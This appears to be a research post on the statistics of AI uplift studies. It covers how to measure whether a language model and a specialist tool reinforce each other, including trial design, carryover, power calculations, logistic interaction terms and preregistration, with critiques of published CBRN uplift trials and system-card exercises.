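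The models' own scores also give a rough estimate of pM, the missing condition. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% when they had models. If novices without the internet copied an average model's answers, pM would be about 41.1%. Since p0 must lie between zero and roughly 10.4%, the interaction contrast would be between about −10 points and zero. For questions of this kind, a model and the web probably replace more than reinforce each other.

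### Creating a plan and revising one

People also use models to improve work they have already done. The Amazon-led study by Gupta and colleagues calls help with creating a plan from scratch generative uplift, and help with improving an existing plan revisionist uplift. It had three groups of novices in each of four areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second.
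- The control-only group planned without the model and did not return.
- The treatment-only group planned with the model from the start and did not return.

To measure generative uplift, the researchers compared the treatment-only group's plans with all the plans people wrote without the model on the first day. For revisionist uplift, they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans. Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The groups listed in the paper add up to 531 participants, but its stated total is 527.

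The study counted uplift as material only if both comparisons were statistically significant and both differences were at least 10% of the scale's range. Only the radiological area met this standard. In at least one area, the generative and revisionist effects were significant in opposite directions, so measuring only one effect could have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. Because the rule requires both differences, a model that greatly helps people start but adds nothing to a finished plan would not pass, even though starting may be the harder part for a novice.

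The researchers could have separated the model's help from the benefit of a second day's work by asking the control-only group to return and revise without the model. If, for example, plans improved from 40 to 52 points when people revised with the model and from 40 to 48 when they revised without it, the model's revisionist uplift would be 4 points instead of 12.

It also matters whether people with the model could still search the web. Gupta and colleagues write that the groups without the model had a search engine "instead", which could mean that each group had only one of the two. The generative comparison would then give pM − pT, the difference between having only the model and having only the search engine, rather than the conditional uplift of adding a model to search.

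### Developers' trials with experts

AI developers publish a system card, a report on abilities and safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which experts with PhD-level training wrote a detailed virology protocol. Participants with access to the model scored 0.668 on average, 1.97 times the score of a control group with only the internet. Anthropic had decided in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign.

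The result fell just short of that threshold. The ratio implies that the control group scored about 0.339, and twice that is 0.678, only 0.01 more than the experts with the model scored. The description of the trial doesn't give the number of participants, so we can't judge how easily chance could have moved the result across the threshold.

The same card compares this with an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4, in which experts with the model scored 0.498 and the ratio was 1.82, so the control group scored about 0.274. The ratio rose only slightly between the trials, but the difference between the groups rose by almost half, from 0.22 to 0.33. Participants had four days in the later trial and two in the earlier one, and the extra time helped the control group as well. Giving the control group more time makes a threshold based on a ratio harder to cross, even if the model adds more points than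 before.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports several exercises with human participants. In one, seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group but doesn't give the scores in its summary of the results. With only three people in the control group, one unusually strong or weak chemist could greatly change the size of the effect. In another exercise, five teams of three worked on a biological scenario with the model, and the card describes no team without it. The teams reported moderate to high uplift based on their opinions of how they would have done without the model.

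A third exercise concerned protecting a crop from disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with a person skilled in using language models. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs, and Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. But if all six pairs had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Also, no pair worked without the model, so the exercise can't show whether the specialists would have been ahead without it.

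In the biological exercises, the model generally came with web search and research tools. Even a comparison with a good control group would therefore measure only the combined effect of the model and its tools. Separating their effects would require another group that had the model but not those tools.

### The missing groups

None of these trials measured all four success rates for people.

| Trial | Participants | Rates measured | Needed for the interaction contrast |
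|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | pT, pMT | Model without internet, and neither |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | pT, pMT | Model without internet, and neither |
| Gupta and colleagues | About 530 novices | pT, and either pM or pMT | Neither, and whichever model condition is missing |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 novices | pT, pMT | Model without internet, and neither, with no expert help |
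| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level experts | pT, pMT | Model without internet, and neither |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 chemists | 10 experts | pT, pMT | Model without internet, and neither |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 teams | 15 people in five teams | pMT | All three other groups |

In all of them, the tool was the internet. No trial here randomly assigned people to have or not have a specialist program.

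### A four-condition trial with a harmless task

A trial of a specialist program can use a safe task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that are safe, hard enough that few people in the control group finish, similar to the activity of concern, divisible into separate stages, and possible to score objectively. Designing a small bridge would meet most of these criteria. Participants would arrange standard parts so that the bridge carries a given load within a fixed budget. They would use a structural analysis program, which calculates the force on each part and shows which parts would fail. As with a biological design tool, they would have to turn a plain-language goal into strictly formatted input and then interpret technical output. The task would not test manual laboratory skill.

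Researchers need a pilot to set the task's difficulty. A task can be too hard, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where almost nobody completed it, or so easy that the combination has no room to do better. Ideally, a few people succeed without help, and many still fail when they have both the program and the model.

Participants are split into four groups, which have neither component, only the program, only the model, or both. All four groups have the same printed handbook and no internet access. The model-only group must have code execution switched off, because otherwise the model could write its own structural analysis. The plan must also state whether the model in the group with both components can run the program itself or only advise the participant, since this could affect the results.

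**Training.** All participants learn to use both the program and the model before finding out their group. If the training came afterwards, the groups would differ in training as well as access. Participants should get as much training as the users the trial is meant to represent. A full course would raise pT and make the model much less useful for operating the program, while a ten-minute introduction might leave the program-only group unable to start.

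**Random assignment.** A computer assigns each person to one of the four groups, and nobody can predict or change the result. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician do this with a public source of random numbers. Before assignment, the bridge trial should also give everyone a short design problem to work on without help. Adjusting for those scores in the analysis removes some of the noise caused by differences in ability.

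To keep grading blind, participants submit their designs in a standard format under a code, and a separate simulator tests whether each bridge holds. This is safer than asking experts to grade written plans, because the writing can reveal which group a participant was in. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models wrote about 38 more words per response and used more step-by-step lists. Where a trial does need human graders, they should also guess each participant's group. Guesses that beat chance would show that the blinding had failed.

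Researchers can check what participants used by logging each run of the program and each message to the model, and by asking about outside help in an exit survey. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI. The logs should also record what the model recommended, so that researchers can tell whether participants received bad advice or ignored good advice.

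**Analysis by assigned group.** The main analysis counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who never ran the program. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10 succeed with neither component, 20 with the program, 35 with the model and 65 with both. The interaction contrast is 65 − 35 − 20 + 10 = +20 points. In the group with both, 30 people never ran the program, and 13 of them succeeded, compared with 52 of the 70 who ran it. If the researchers excluded those 30 people, the group's success rate would rise to 74% and the contrast to about 29 points. The extra 9 points could arise simply because the people who ran the program were more able.

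Estimating the interaction contrast takes many more participants than comparing two groups. Running the model on the same task with no person, both with and without the program, takes less work and would show whether the participants made the model's results better or worse.

### One condition each, or several in turn

In a parallel trial, like the one above, each person works in one condition. In a crossover trial, each person does several similar tasks under different conditions. Comparing people with themselves keeps differences in ability between people from affecting the comparison, so a crossover trial can need far fewer participants. This is useful for studying experts, who are scarce and vary widely in skill.

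When the same people are tested with and without a model, the first condition can affect their performance in the second, which is called carryover. Suppose people succeed 30% of the time without a model and 50% with it, but keep half of that gain when they later work without it. Those who start without the model go from 30% to 50%, an uplift of 20 points. Those who start with it go from 50% to 40%, an apparent uplift of 10. If half the participants follow each order, the average measured uplift is 15 points instead of 20. In drug trials, a long enough break between conditions lets the first drug wear off, but people don't reliably forget what they learned from a model.

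Carryover can also distort the interaction contrast. If people learn from the model how to run the structural program, they will do better when they later have the program alone. That raises pT and makes the synergy look smaller than it is.

In part of the trial by Zhang and colleagues, ten participants did many tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Anything they learned from a model could have helped them on the next task without one, which would make the measured uplift too small. Because the order was fixed, they could also predict their next condition. Randomly assigning the condition for each task would prevent them from predicting it, but they could still carry over what they had learned.

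When each participant works under all four conditions, researchers can vary the order to estimate the carryover from one task to the next. Four orders are enough for each condition to appear once in every position and to follow each of the others exactly once. Researchers cannot use this design to estimate the effects of everything a person has learned so far. They can also analyse each person's first task separately, since no earlier task could have affected it. That analysis has the advantages of a parallel trial but uses only a quarter of the data.

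Parallel groups are better for novices because they have the most to learn from a model. A crossover is easier to justify for experts doing tasks that teach them little, such as routine analyses in their own field.

### Are restricted control groups realistic?

A common objection to these trials is that their control groups face limits that real attackers would not. Hong and colleagues let participants read online forums but not post questions, blocked email and messaging, and forbade study outside the sessions. A four-condition trial is even less realistic, because one of its groups has a language model but no internet, and hardly anyone is in that position.

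Some restrictions are easy to relax, such as a ban on asking questions on forums. If both groups can use forums, access to the model is still the only difference that the researchers impose, and the conditions are closer to real life. But the control group might then receive answers that someone else got from a model. The quality of the help would also vary between participants, which adds noise.

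Other restrictions are essential to the question. A trial can show whether a model and a tool reinforce each other only if some participants really lack the model and some really lack the tool. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to everything its users already have. An artificial group with no internet is irrelevant to that decision, so one comparison can't serve both purposes well.

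A larger version of the bridge study could add two groups with unrestricted internet access and the structural program, and give the model to only one of them. The difference between these two groups would estimate the model's uplift in realistic conditions, while the four restricted groups would show how much of the effect depends on combining the model with the program.

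## Estimating the interaction and planning the sample

In the hypothetical bridge trial, with 100 people in each group, the interaction contrast was 20 points. A repeat with 400 different people would give a different figure, and the standard error (SE) describes how far such figures typically stray from the true value. Each measured rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of people in that group. The four variances add up, even for the rates that the contrast subtracts, because an error in any rate shifts the result:

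SE = √[ p0(1 − p0)/n0 + pM(1 − pM)/nM + pT(1 − pT)/nT + pMT(1 − pMT)/nMT ]

With rates of 10%, 20%, 35% and 65%, the standard error is 8.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 4 to 36 points.

Researchers have to test the interaction contrast itself. A common mistake is to test the model's uplift separately with and without the tool, and to infer an interaction if only one result is statistically significant. In the invented case A, with 40 attempts per condition, the model's uplift is significant with the tool but not without it (15 points, interval −1 to 31), yet the interval for the interaction contrast includes zero.

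### Running agents on the same tasks

The formula assumes four separate groups. Agents usually attempt the same tasks in every condition, which allows a more precise comparison. For each task i, the researcher calculates a contrast from that task's own success rates:

dᵢ = pMT,i − pM,i − pT,i + p0,i

The overall contrast is the average of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks. This extends the paired analysis that Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for comparing two models. A hard task lowers the success rate in all four conditions, and much of that effect cancels in the subtraction.

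How much pairing helps depends on how similar the contrast is from task to task. The two invented task sets below both have overall rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%, which give a contrast of 5 points. The "neither" condition is a script that makes random attempts, so its rate can be above zero.

| Task set | Tasks | Neither | Tool | Model | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | First half | 20% | 40% | 50% | 80% | +10 |
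| Steady | Second half | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Mixed | First half | 0% | 0% | 10% | 40% | +30 |
| Mixed | Second half | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% | −20 |

Suppose each condition covers 100 tasks with ten runs of each. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Design or calculation | Steady set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each condition | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Same tasks in every condition | 2.3 | 3.5 |
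| Same tasks, unlimited runs of each | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Treating all 1,000 runs per condition as independent | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Pairing cuts the standard error by more than half for the steady set but only slightly for the mixed set. In the mixed set, the model and the tool reinforce each other on half the tasks and duplicate each other on the rest, so the result depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose.

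### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

Ten runs of one task share that task's difficulty, so they contain less information than single runs of ten tasks. The calculation in the last row of the table ignores this. For the mixed set, it gives a standard error of 2.7 points instead of the correct 3.5. With 100 runs of each task, it would give 0.8 instead of the correct 2.6.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of variance for a success rate. The same separation works for the contrast:

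SE² = (τ² + W/K) / m

Here m is the number of tasks, K is the number of runs per task in each condition, τ² is the variance of the true contrast across tasks, and W is the within-task variance of a single run, averaged over tasks and summed over the four conditions. Adding runs reduces only the contribution from W/K, whereas adding tasks reduces the contributions from both τ² and W/K.

This affects whether to add tasks or repeat them. Detecting the 5-point contrast with 80% power in the mixed set requires about 2,130 tasks with one run per condition, or about 390 tasks with ten. The first plan takes about 8,500 runs in total and the second about 15,600. In the steady set, the two plans take nearly the same number of runs, roughly 6,200 and 6,500. Repeating tasks therefore makes sense mainly when new tasks are scarce or expensive to write.

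In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs is usually larger than variation between questions, so averaging several runs can improve precision considerably. But an interaction may vary more from task to task than a difference between two similar models does.

If researchers draw conclusions only about the tasks in the test, the variance between tasks doesn't matter, and enough runs can make the uncertainty as small as they like. But they nearly always use uplift studies to draw conclusions about other tasks, and more runs on the same tasks can't remove the uncertainty that comes from variance between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs also can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks.

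Miller advises against replacing repeated runs with a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model's answers less random. He argues that this changes the system under test and may only move the variance elsewhere. In his example of true-or-false questions with evenly spread difficulty, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, and further runs can't reduce that variance.

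### Resampling by task

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. For an agent experiment with 100 tasks, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn task, keep every run from all four conditions together.
3. Calculate the interaction contrast from this sample.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

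Drawing individual runs instead would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful for more complicated quantities, such as a contrast calculated from a regression.

Tasks can also be related, for example because they use the same protein, codebase or passage of text. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. When tasks are related, the researcher should draw whole groups of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases, drawing whole questions rather than individual wordings. It also cites Messing's (2026) finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

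*evalci* (2026), a Python library, collects standard methods for paired and clustered comparisons. The paired analysis reduces each task to one number, dᵢ, so most software that can analyse task scores can also analyse an interaction.

### A logistic model with an interaction term

Simple subtraction is enough for a balanced experiment. A regression is more flexible when some runs are missing, when the same people attempt several tasks, or when researchers want to adjust for participants' earlier scores. A mixed-effects logistic model for the chance of success on task i is

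log odds = β0 + βM × M + βT × T + βMT × M × T + uᵢ

M is 1 when the language model is present and 0 when it is absent, and T is defined the same way for the tool. The random effect uᵢ raises or lowers the odds of success on task i in every condition. If the same people attempt several tasks, the statistical model also needs a random effect for each person. Zhang and colleagues' study of novices included terms for both participants and questions when comparing how people with and without language models wrote their answers.

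The random effects have to group results finely enough to capture differences between questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions. A regression with a random effect only for each subject area gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two models. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a direct paired test.

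Using a single uᵢ per task still means assuming that the interaction is the same in every task on the log-odds scale. This would be wrong for the mixed set and would make the interval too narrow. Letting βM, βT and βMT vary between tasks as well fixes this, but such models often fail to fit when there are few tasks. Mandujano Reyes also warns that the software may estimate the variation between clusters as zero and so hide it. Resampling by task is a useful check.

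### Turning log odds back into success rates

The coefficient βMT is the logarithm of an odds ratio, and it compares the combined result with the constant-odds prediction, not the additive one. At rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%, the odds with both components are 0.818 and the constant-odds prediction is 0.964, so βMT = ln(0.818/0.964) = −0.16, although the interaction contrast is +5 percentage points. A reader who saw only βMT would conclude that the model and the tool partly replace each other.

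Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, show that in a nonlinear model the effect of an interaction on the probability of success differs from the interaction coefficient and can have the opposite sign. The significance test that standard software prints for the coefficient doesn't apply to this effect. They reviewed 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly. Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd (2011), in *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, extend the analysis to difference-in-differences models, where the quantity of interest has the same form as the interaction contrast.

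To estimate the additive contrast from a fitted model, the researcher predicts each task's chance of success in all four conditions, including that task's uᵢ. The researcher then averages the predictions within each condition and calculates the contrast from the four averages. To get an interval, the researcher repeats the calculation many times, either drawing new coefficients according to their estimated uncertainty or refitting the model to resampled tasks.

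Setting uᵢ to zero is a shortcut that gives the rates for a task of typical difficulty. In this example, half the tasks have uᵢ = +2 and half have uᵢ = −2, and all tasks have the same coefficients.

| | Neither | Tool | Model | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task of typical difficulty (uᵢ = 0) | 10% | 20% | 30% | 45% | +5 |
| Average over all tasks | 23% | 34% | 41% | 48% | −4 |

The sign changes because the combination has little room to improve on the easier tasks. If a decision depends on how many attempts succeed overall, −4 is the relevant figure.

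When an autonomous agent's p0 is zero by construction, βMT has no finite value, so the contrast has to be estimated from the task-level differences.

### Why interactions need large samples

Let N be the total number of people, divided equally among the four conditions, and let σ be the standard deviation of individual results. A main effect compares one half of the sample with the other, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. The interaction contrast combines the means of the four quarters, and its standard error is twice as large, 4σ/√N. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample.

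Interactions are often smaller than main effects. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Gelman takes an interaction half the size of the main effect as a reasonable starting point. Halving the effect size multiplies the required sample by another four, bringing it to sixteen times the sample needed for the main effect.

| Effect when the other component is absent | Effect when it is present | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
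|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |

The last row describes a specialist program that a novice can't operate without a language model. A trial that can detect the program's main effect can also detect the interaction. The factor of sixteen applies to components that each help alone and reinforce each other only moderately.

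The multiples are smaller when the interaction is compared with a conditional uplift, such as pMT − pT, because a conditional uplift is estimated from only half the sample. Simulations in an earlier post by Gelman (2018) give a standard error of 0.89 for such an effect and 1.26 for the interaction, a ratio of √2. Estimating the interaction therefore requires twice the sample needed for a conditional uplift of the same size, and eight times the sample needed for a conditional uplift twice as large as the interaction.

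### Two worked sample sizes

Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the effect to detect and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the conditions in the comparison. The squared term is about 7.85.

For the rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 45% used to compare the no-synergy rules, V is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.21 + 0.2475 = 0.7075. The interaction is 0.05, so n is 7.85 × 0.7075/0.0025, or about 2,220 people per condition and nearly 8,900 in total. The model's uplift given the tool is 0.25 and involves only two conditions, so V is 0.4075 and n is about 50 per condition.

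With 100 people per condition, a trial would easily detect the conditional uplift but would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the interaction. A significant estimate of the interaction could also mislead readers. With a standard error of 8.4 points, a positive estimate would have to exceed 16.5 points to be significant, which is more than three times the true value.

The two-step task with rates of 4%, 16%, 16% and 64% needs a much smaller sample. Its contrast is 36 points and V is 0.5376, so the formula gives about 33 people per condition. This figure is rough because the formula assumes that the estimated contrast follows a normal distribution, and a group of 33 people with a 4% success rate would average only 1.3 successes. About one such group in four would have none.

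Simulation avoids this approximation. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* describes how to generate many random datasets from the assumed rates, analyse each one as planned, and count how often the interaction is significant. A simulation can also include repeated runs, dropouts and differences between tasks.

The assumed success rates are the weakest part of any power calculation. In the eight-week laboratory trial, far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had planned for. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with models. If all four rates in the two-step task were half as high, the required sample would rise from 33 to about 93 per condition. A plan should therefore give the sample size for several sets of rates, including pessimistic ones.

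### When successes are rare

An interaction is hard to detect when successes are rare, even if the combination raises the success rate several-fold. If the success rate is 1% with neither the model nor the tools, 2% with either alone and 6% with both, the interaction contrast is 3 percentage points, and a study would need about 920 people per condition to detect it.

The usual formulas also fail when a group has no successes. They estimate the variance as 0 × 1/n = 0, which would mean the true rate is known exactly. A score interval, which still works at extreme rates, gives 0% to about 10% for no successes among 33 people. There is no uncertainty about p0 only when it is zero by construction.

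Logistic regression has a related problem called separation. If everyone in a condition fails, the best-fitting coefficient is infinite, and software may report a huge estimate with a huge standard error. Zhang and colleagues prepared for this with a penalised regression that pulls extreme coefficients towards zero. The size of the penalty affects the result, so researchers should choose it in advance.

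### Partial credit

Scoring progress uses information that pass/fail scoring discards. Hong and colleagues set an intermediate milestone for each task, but most milestones came too late to distinguish people who had made a good start from those who had barely begun. So they also divided the tasks into smaller steps and fitted an ordinal regression, which estimates the odds of reaching a later step. They found an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to models helped.

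For numerical scores, the standard error formula is the same as before, except that the variance of the scores in each condition replaces p(1 − p). The intervals are often narrower, but the contrast measures something different. For example, the two-step task shows no synergy when each step earns half credit. Completion should therefore stay the main outcome if the decision depends on how many people finish.

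### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for an effect, and updates it with the data. In a hierarchical model, each task has its own interaction, and these interactions come from a common distribution that the model also estimates. Estimates for tasks with little data are pulled towards the average, which prevents a few lucky runs from producing an extreme estimate. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses such a model to stabilize a comparison in which one of three tasks has only a few questions.

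The prior matters most when the data are weak, as they usually are for interactions. In case A, the estimated contrast was 25 points with a standard error of 13. The table shows this estimate combined with each of three normal priors centred on zero.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Resulting estimate | 95% credible interval | Probability that the contrast is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | −6 to 12 | 75% |
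| 20 points | 18 | −4 to 39 | 95% |
| 50 points | 23 | −1 to 48 | 97% |

A researcher who expects small interactions would draw different conclusions from the same experiment than one who has no firm expectation. Both priors are defensible, so the report should include results under several priors. Priors on log odds need particular care. For example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 on β0 implies that the baseline success rate is probably below 1% or above 99%, even though the prior looks vague.

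With few tasks, the prior also strongly affects the estimated variation between tasks. Hong and colleagues had five tasks and tried several models, which gave similar estimates of the average effect but different estimates for individual tasks. In such a study, claims about a particular task are therefore less secure than claims about the average effect.

### Testing many tools

A study that combines a language model with each of ten tools tests ten interactions. If none exists and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The tests are usually related because all ten contrasts share the same estimates of pM and p0, which tends to lower the chance somewhat. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the chance of at least one false positive was 19% with six related comparisons, compared with 26% for independent ones.

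An error in a shared condition also affects all ten contrasts. If the model happens to do unusually well without tools, every contrast comes out too low and the tools may all appear redundant, so ten similar results are not ten separate confirmations. Extra runs in the two shared conditions reduce this error. If every run takes the same resources and results vary about equally in each condition, the most efficient plan gives each shared condition about √10, or 3.2, times as many runs as each of the others.

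The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For ten tools, it requires P < 0.005, and keeping 80% power takes about 70% more data. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. With ten tools, it compares the smallest P value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first P value that misses its threshold. If only three tools are tested and their P values are 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, Bonferroni's method accepts only the first, while Holm's accepts all three.

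Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Zhang and colleagues applied across their benchmarks, instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It suits an early search for tools worth studying further, while Holm's method is better when each positive result could lead to a restriction.

### Showing that there is no important synergy

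A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that synergy is absent. In case B, the true contrast is zero. Even if an experiment with 40 attempts per condition estimated it as exactly zero, the 95% interval would still run from −27 to +27 points.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any interaction large enough to matter. The researcher first sets a margin based on the decision the result will inform. For example, if a developer would consider restricting a tool only if the contrast exceeded 10 points, the margin could be 10 points either way. The test then checks whether the contrast is significantly above −10 and significantly below +10, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −10 and +10.

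With case B's rates, a study needs about 670 attempts per condition to have 80% power to show equivalence within 10 points. If only synergy matters, not redundancy, the researcher can test the upper limit alone, which needs about 480 per condition.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks its method by comparing two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists, and by testing positive controls, where an effect should appear. An uplift study could run one condition twice and analyse the two runs as if they were different conditions. It could also include a task that the model and tools can do together but neither can do alone. If the analysis misses that interaction, its failure to find synergy on other tasks is weak evidence that none exists.

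### What to preregister and report

Medical researchers have guidelines for factorial trials. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) modifies 16 items of a widely used reporting checklist and adds one. A companion *consensus statement for protocols of factorial randomized trials* (2023) lists nine items to settle in the study plan, including how researchers will assess interactions.

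Kahan and colleagues distinguish trials that study an interaction from those that use a factorial design to test two treatments with the sample needed for one. The second kind often compares everyone who received a treatment with everyone who didn't. In the example with rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 45%, this comparison puts the model's uplift at 22.5 points, but the true uplift is 20 points without the tool and 25 with it. Researchers sometimes test for an interaction first and use this comparison if the test isn't significant. Kahan and colleagues advise against this because it can bias the result. With 100 people per condition, the test would miss the 5-point interaction about nine times in ten.

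An uplift study should register the following before data collection:

- the reason for the factorial design, and whether the researchers expect an interaction and in which direction
- the main comparison, such as pMT − pT or the interaction contrast, and the scale for measuring it
- the exact model version, tools, instructions, budgets and safeguards in each condition
- the main outcome, the pass mark, and the treatment of refusals, dropouts and failed runs
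- the number of people or tasks and of runs per task, with the assumed rates behind them
- the regression formula, the unit of resampling, any priors, and the correction for multiple tests
- the smallest interaction that would matter, and the margin for any equivalence test

Plans can change for good reasons. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began, and a separate statistical plan before anyone analysing the data knew which group each person was in. After the study ended, while still blind to the groups, they lowered one success threshold and disclosed the change, which lets readers judge whether the results could have influenced it.

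For each of the four conditions, the report should give the number of people or tasks, successes, and dropouts or exclusions. It should also give the interaction contrast with its confidence interval, whether or not the contrast is significant. Kahan and colleagues ask for both the results by group and the interaction estimate. For agents, researchers should also publish the outcome of every run, labelled by task and condition, because the four overall rates don't show how much the contrast varies between tasks.
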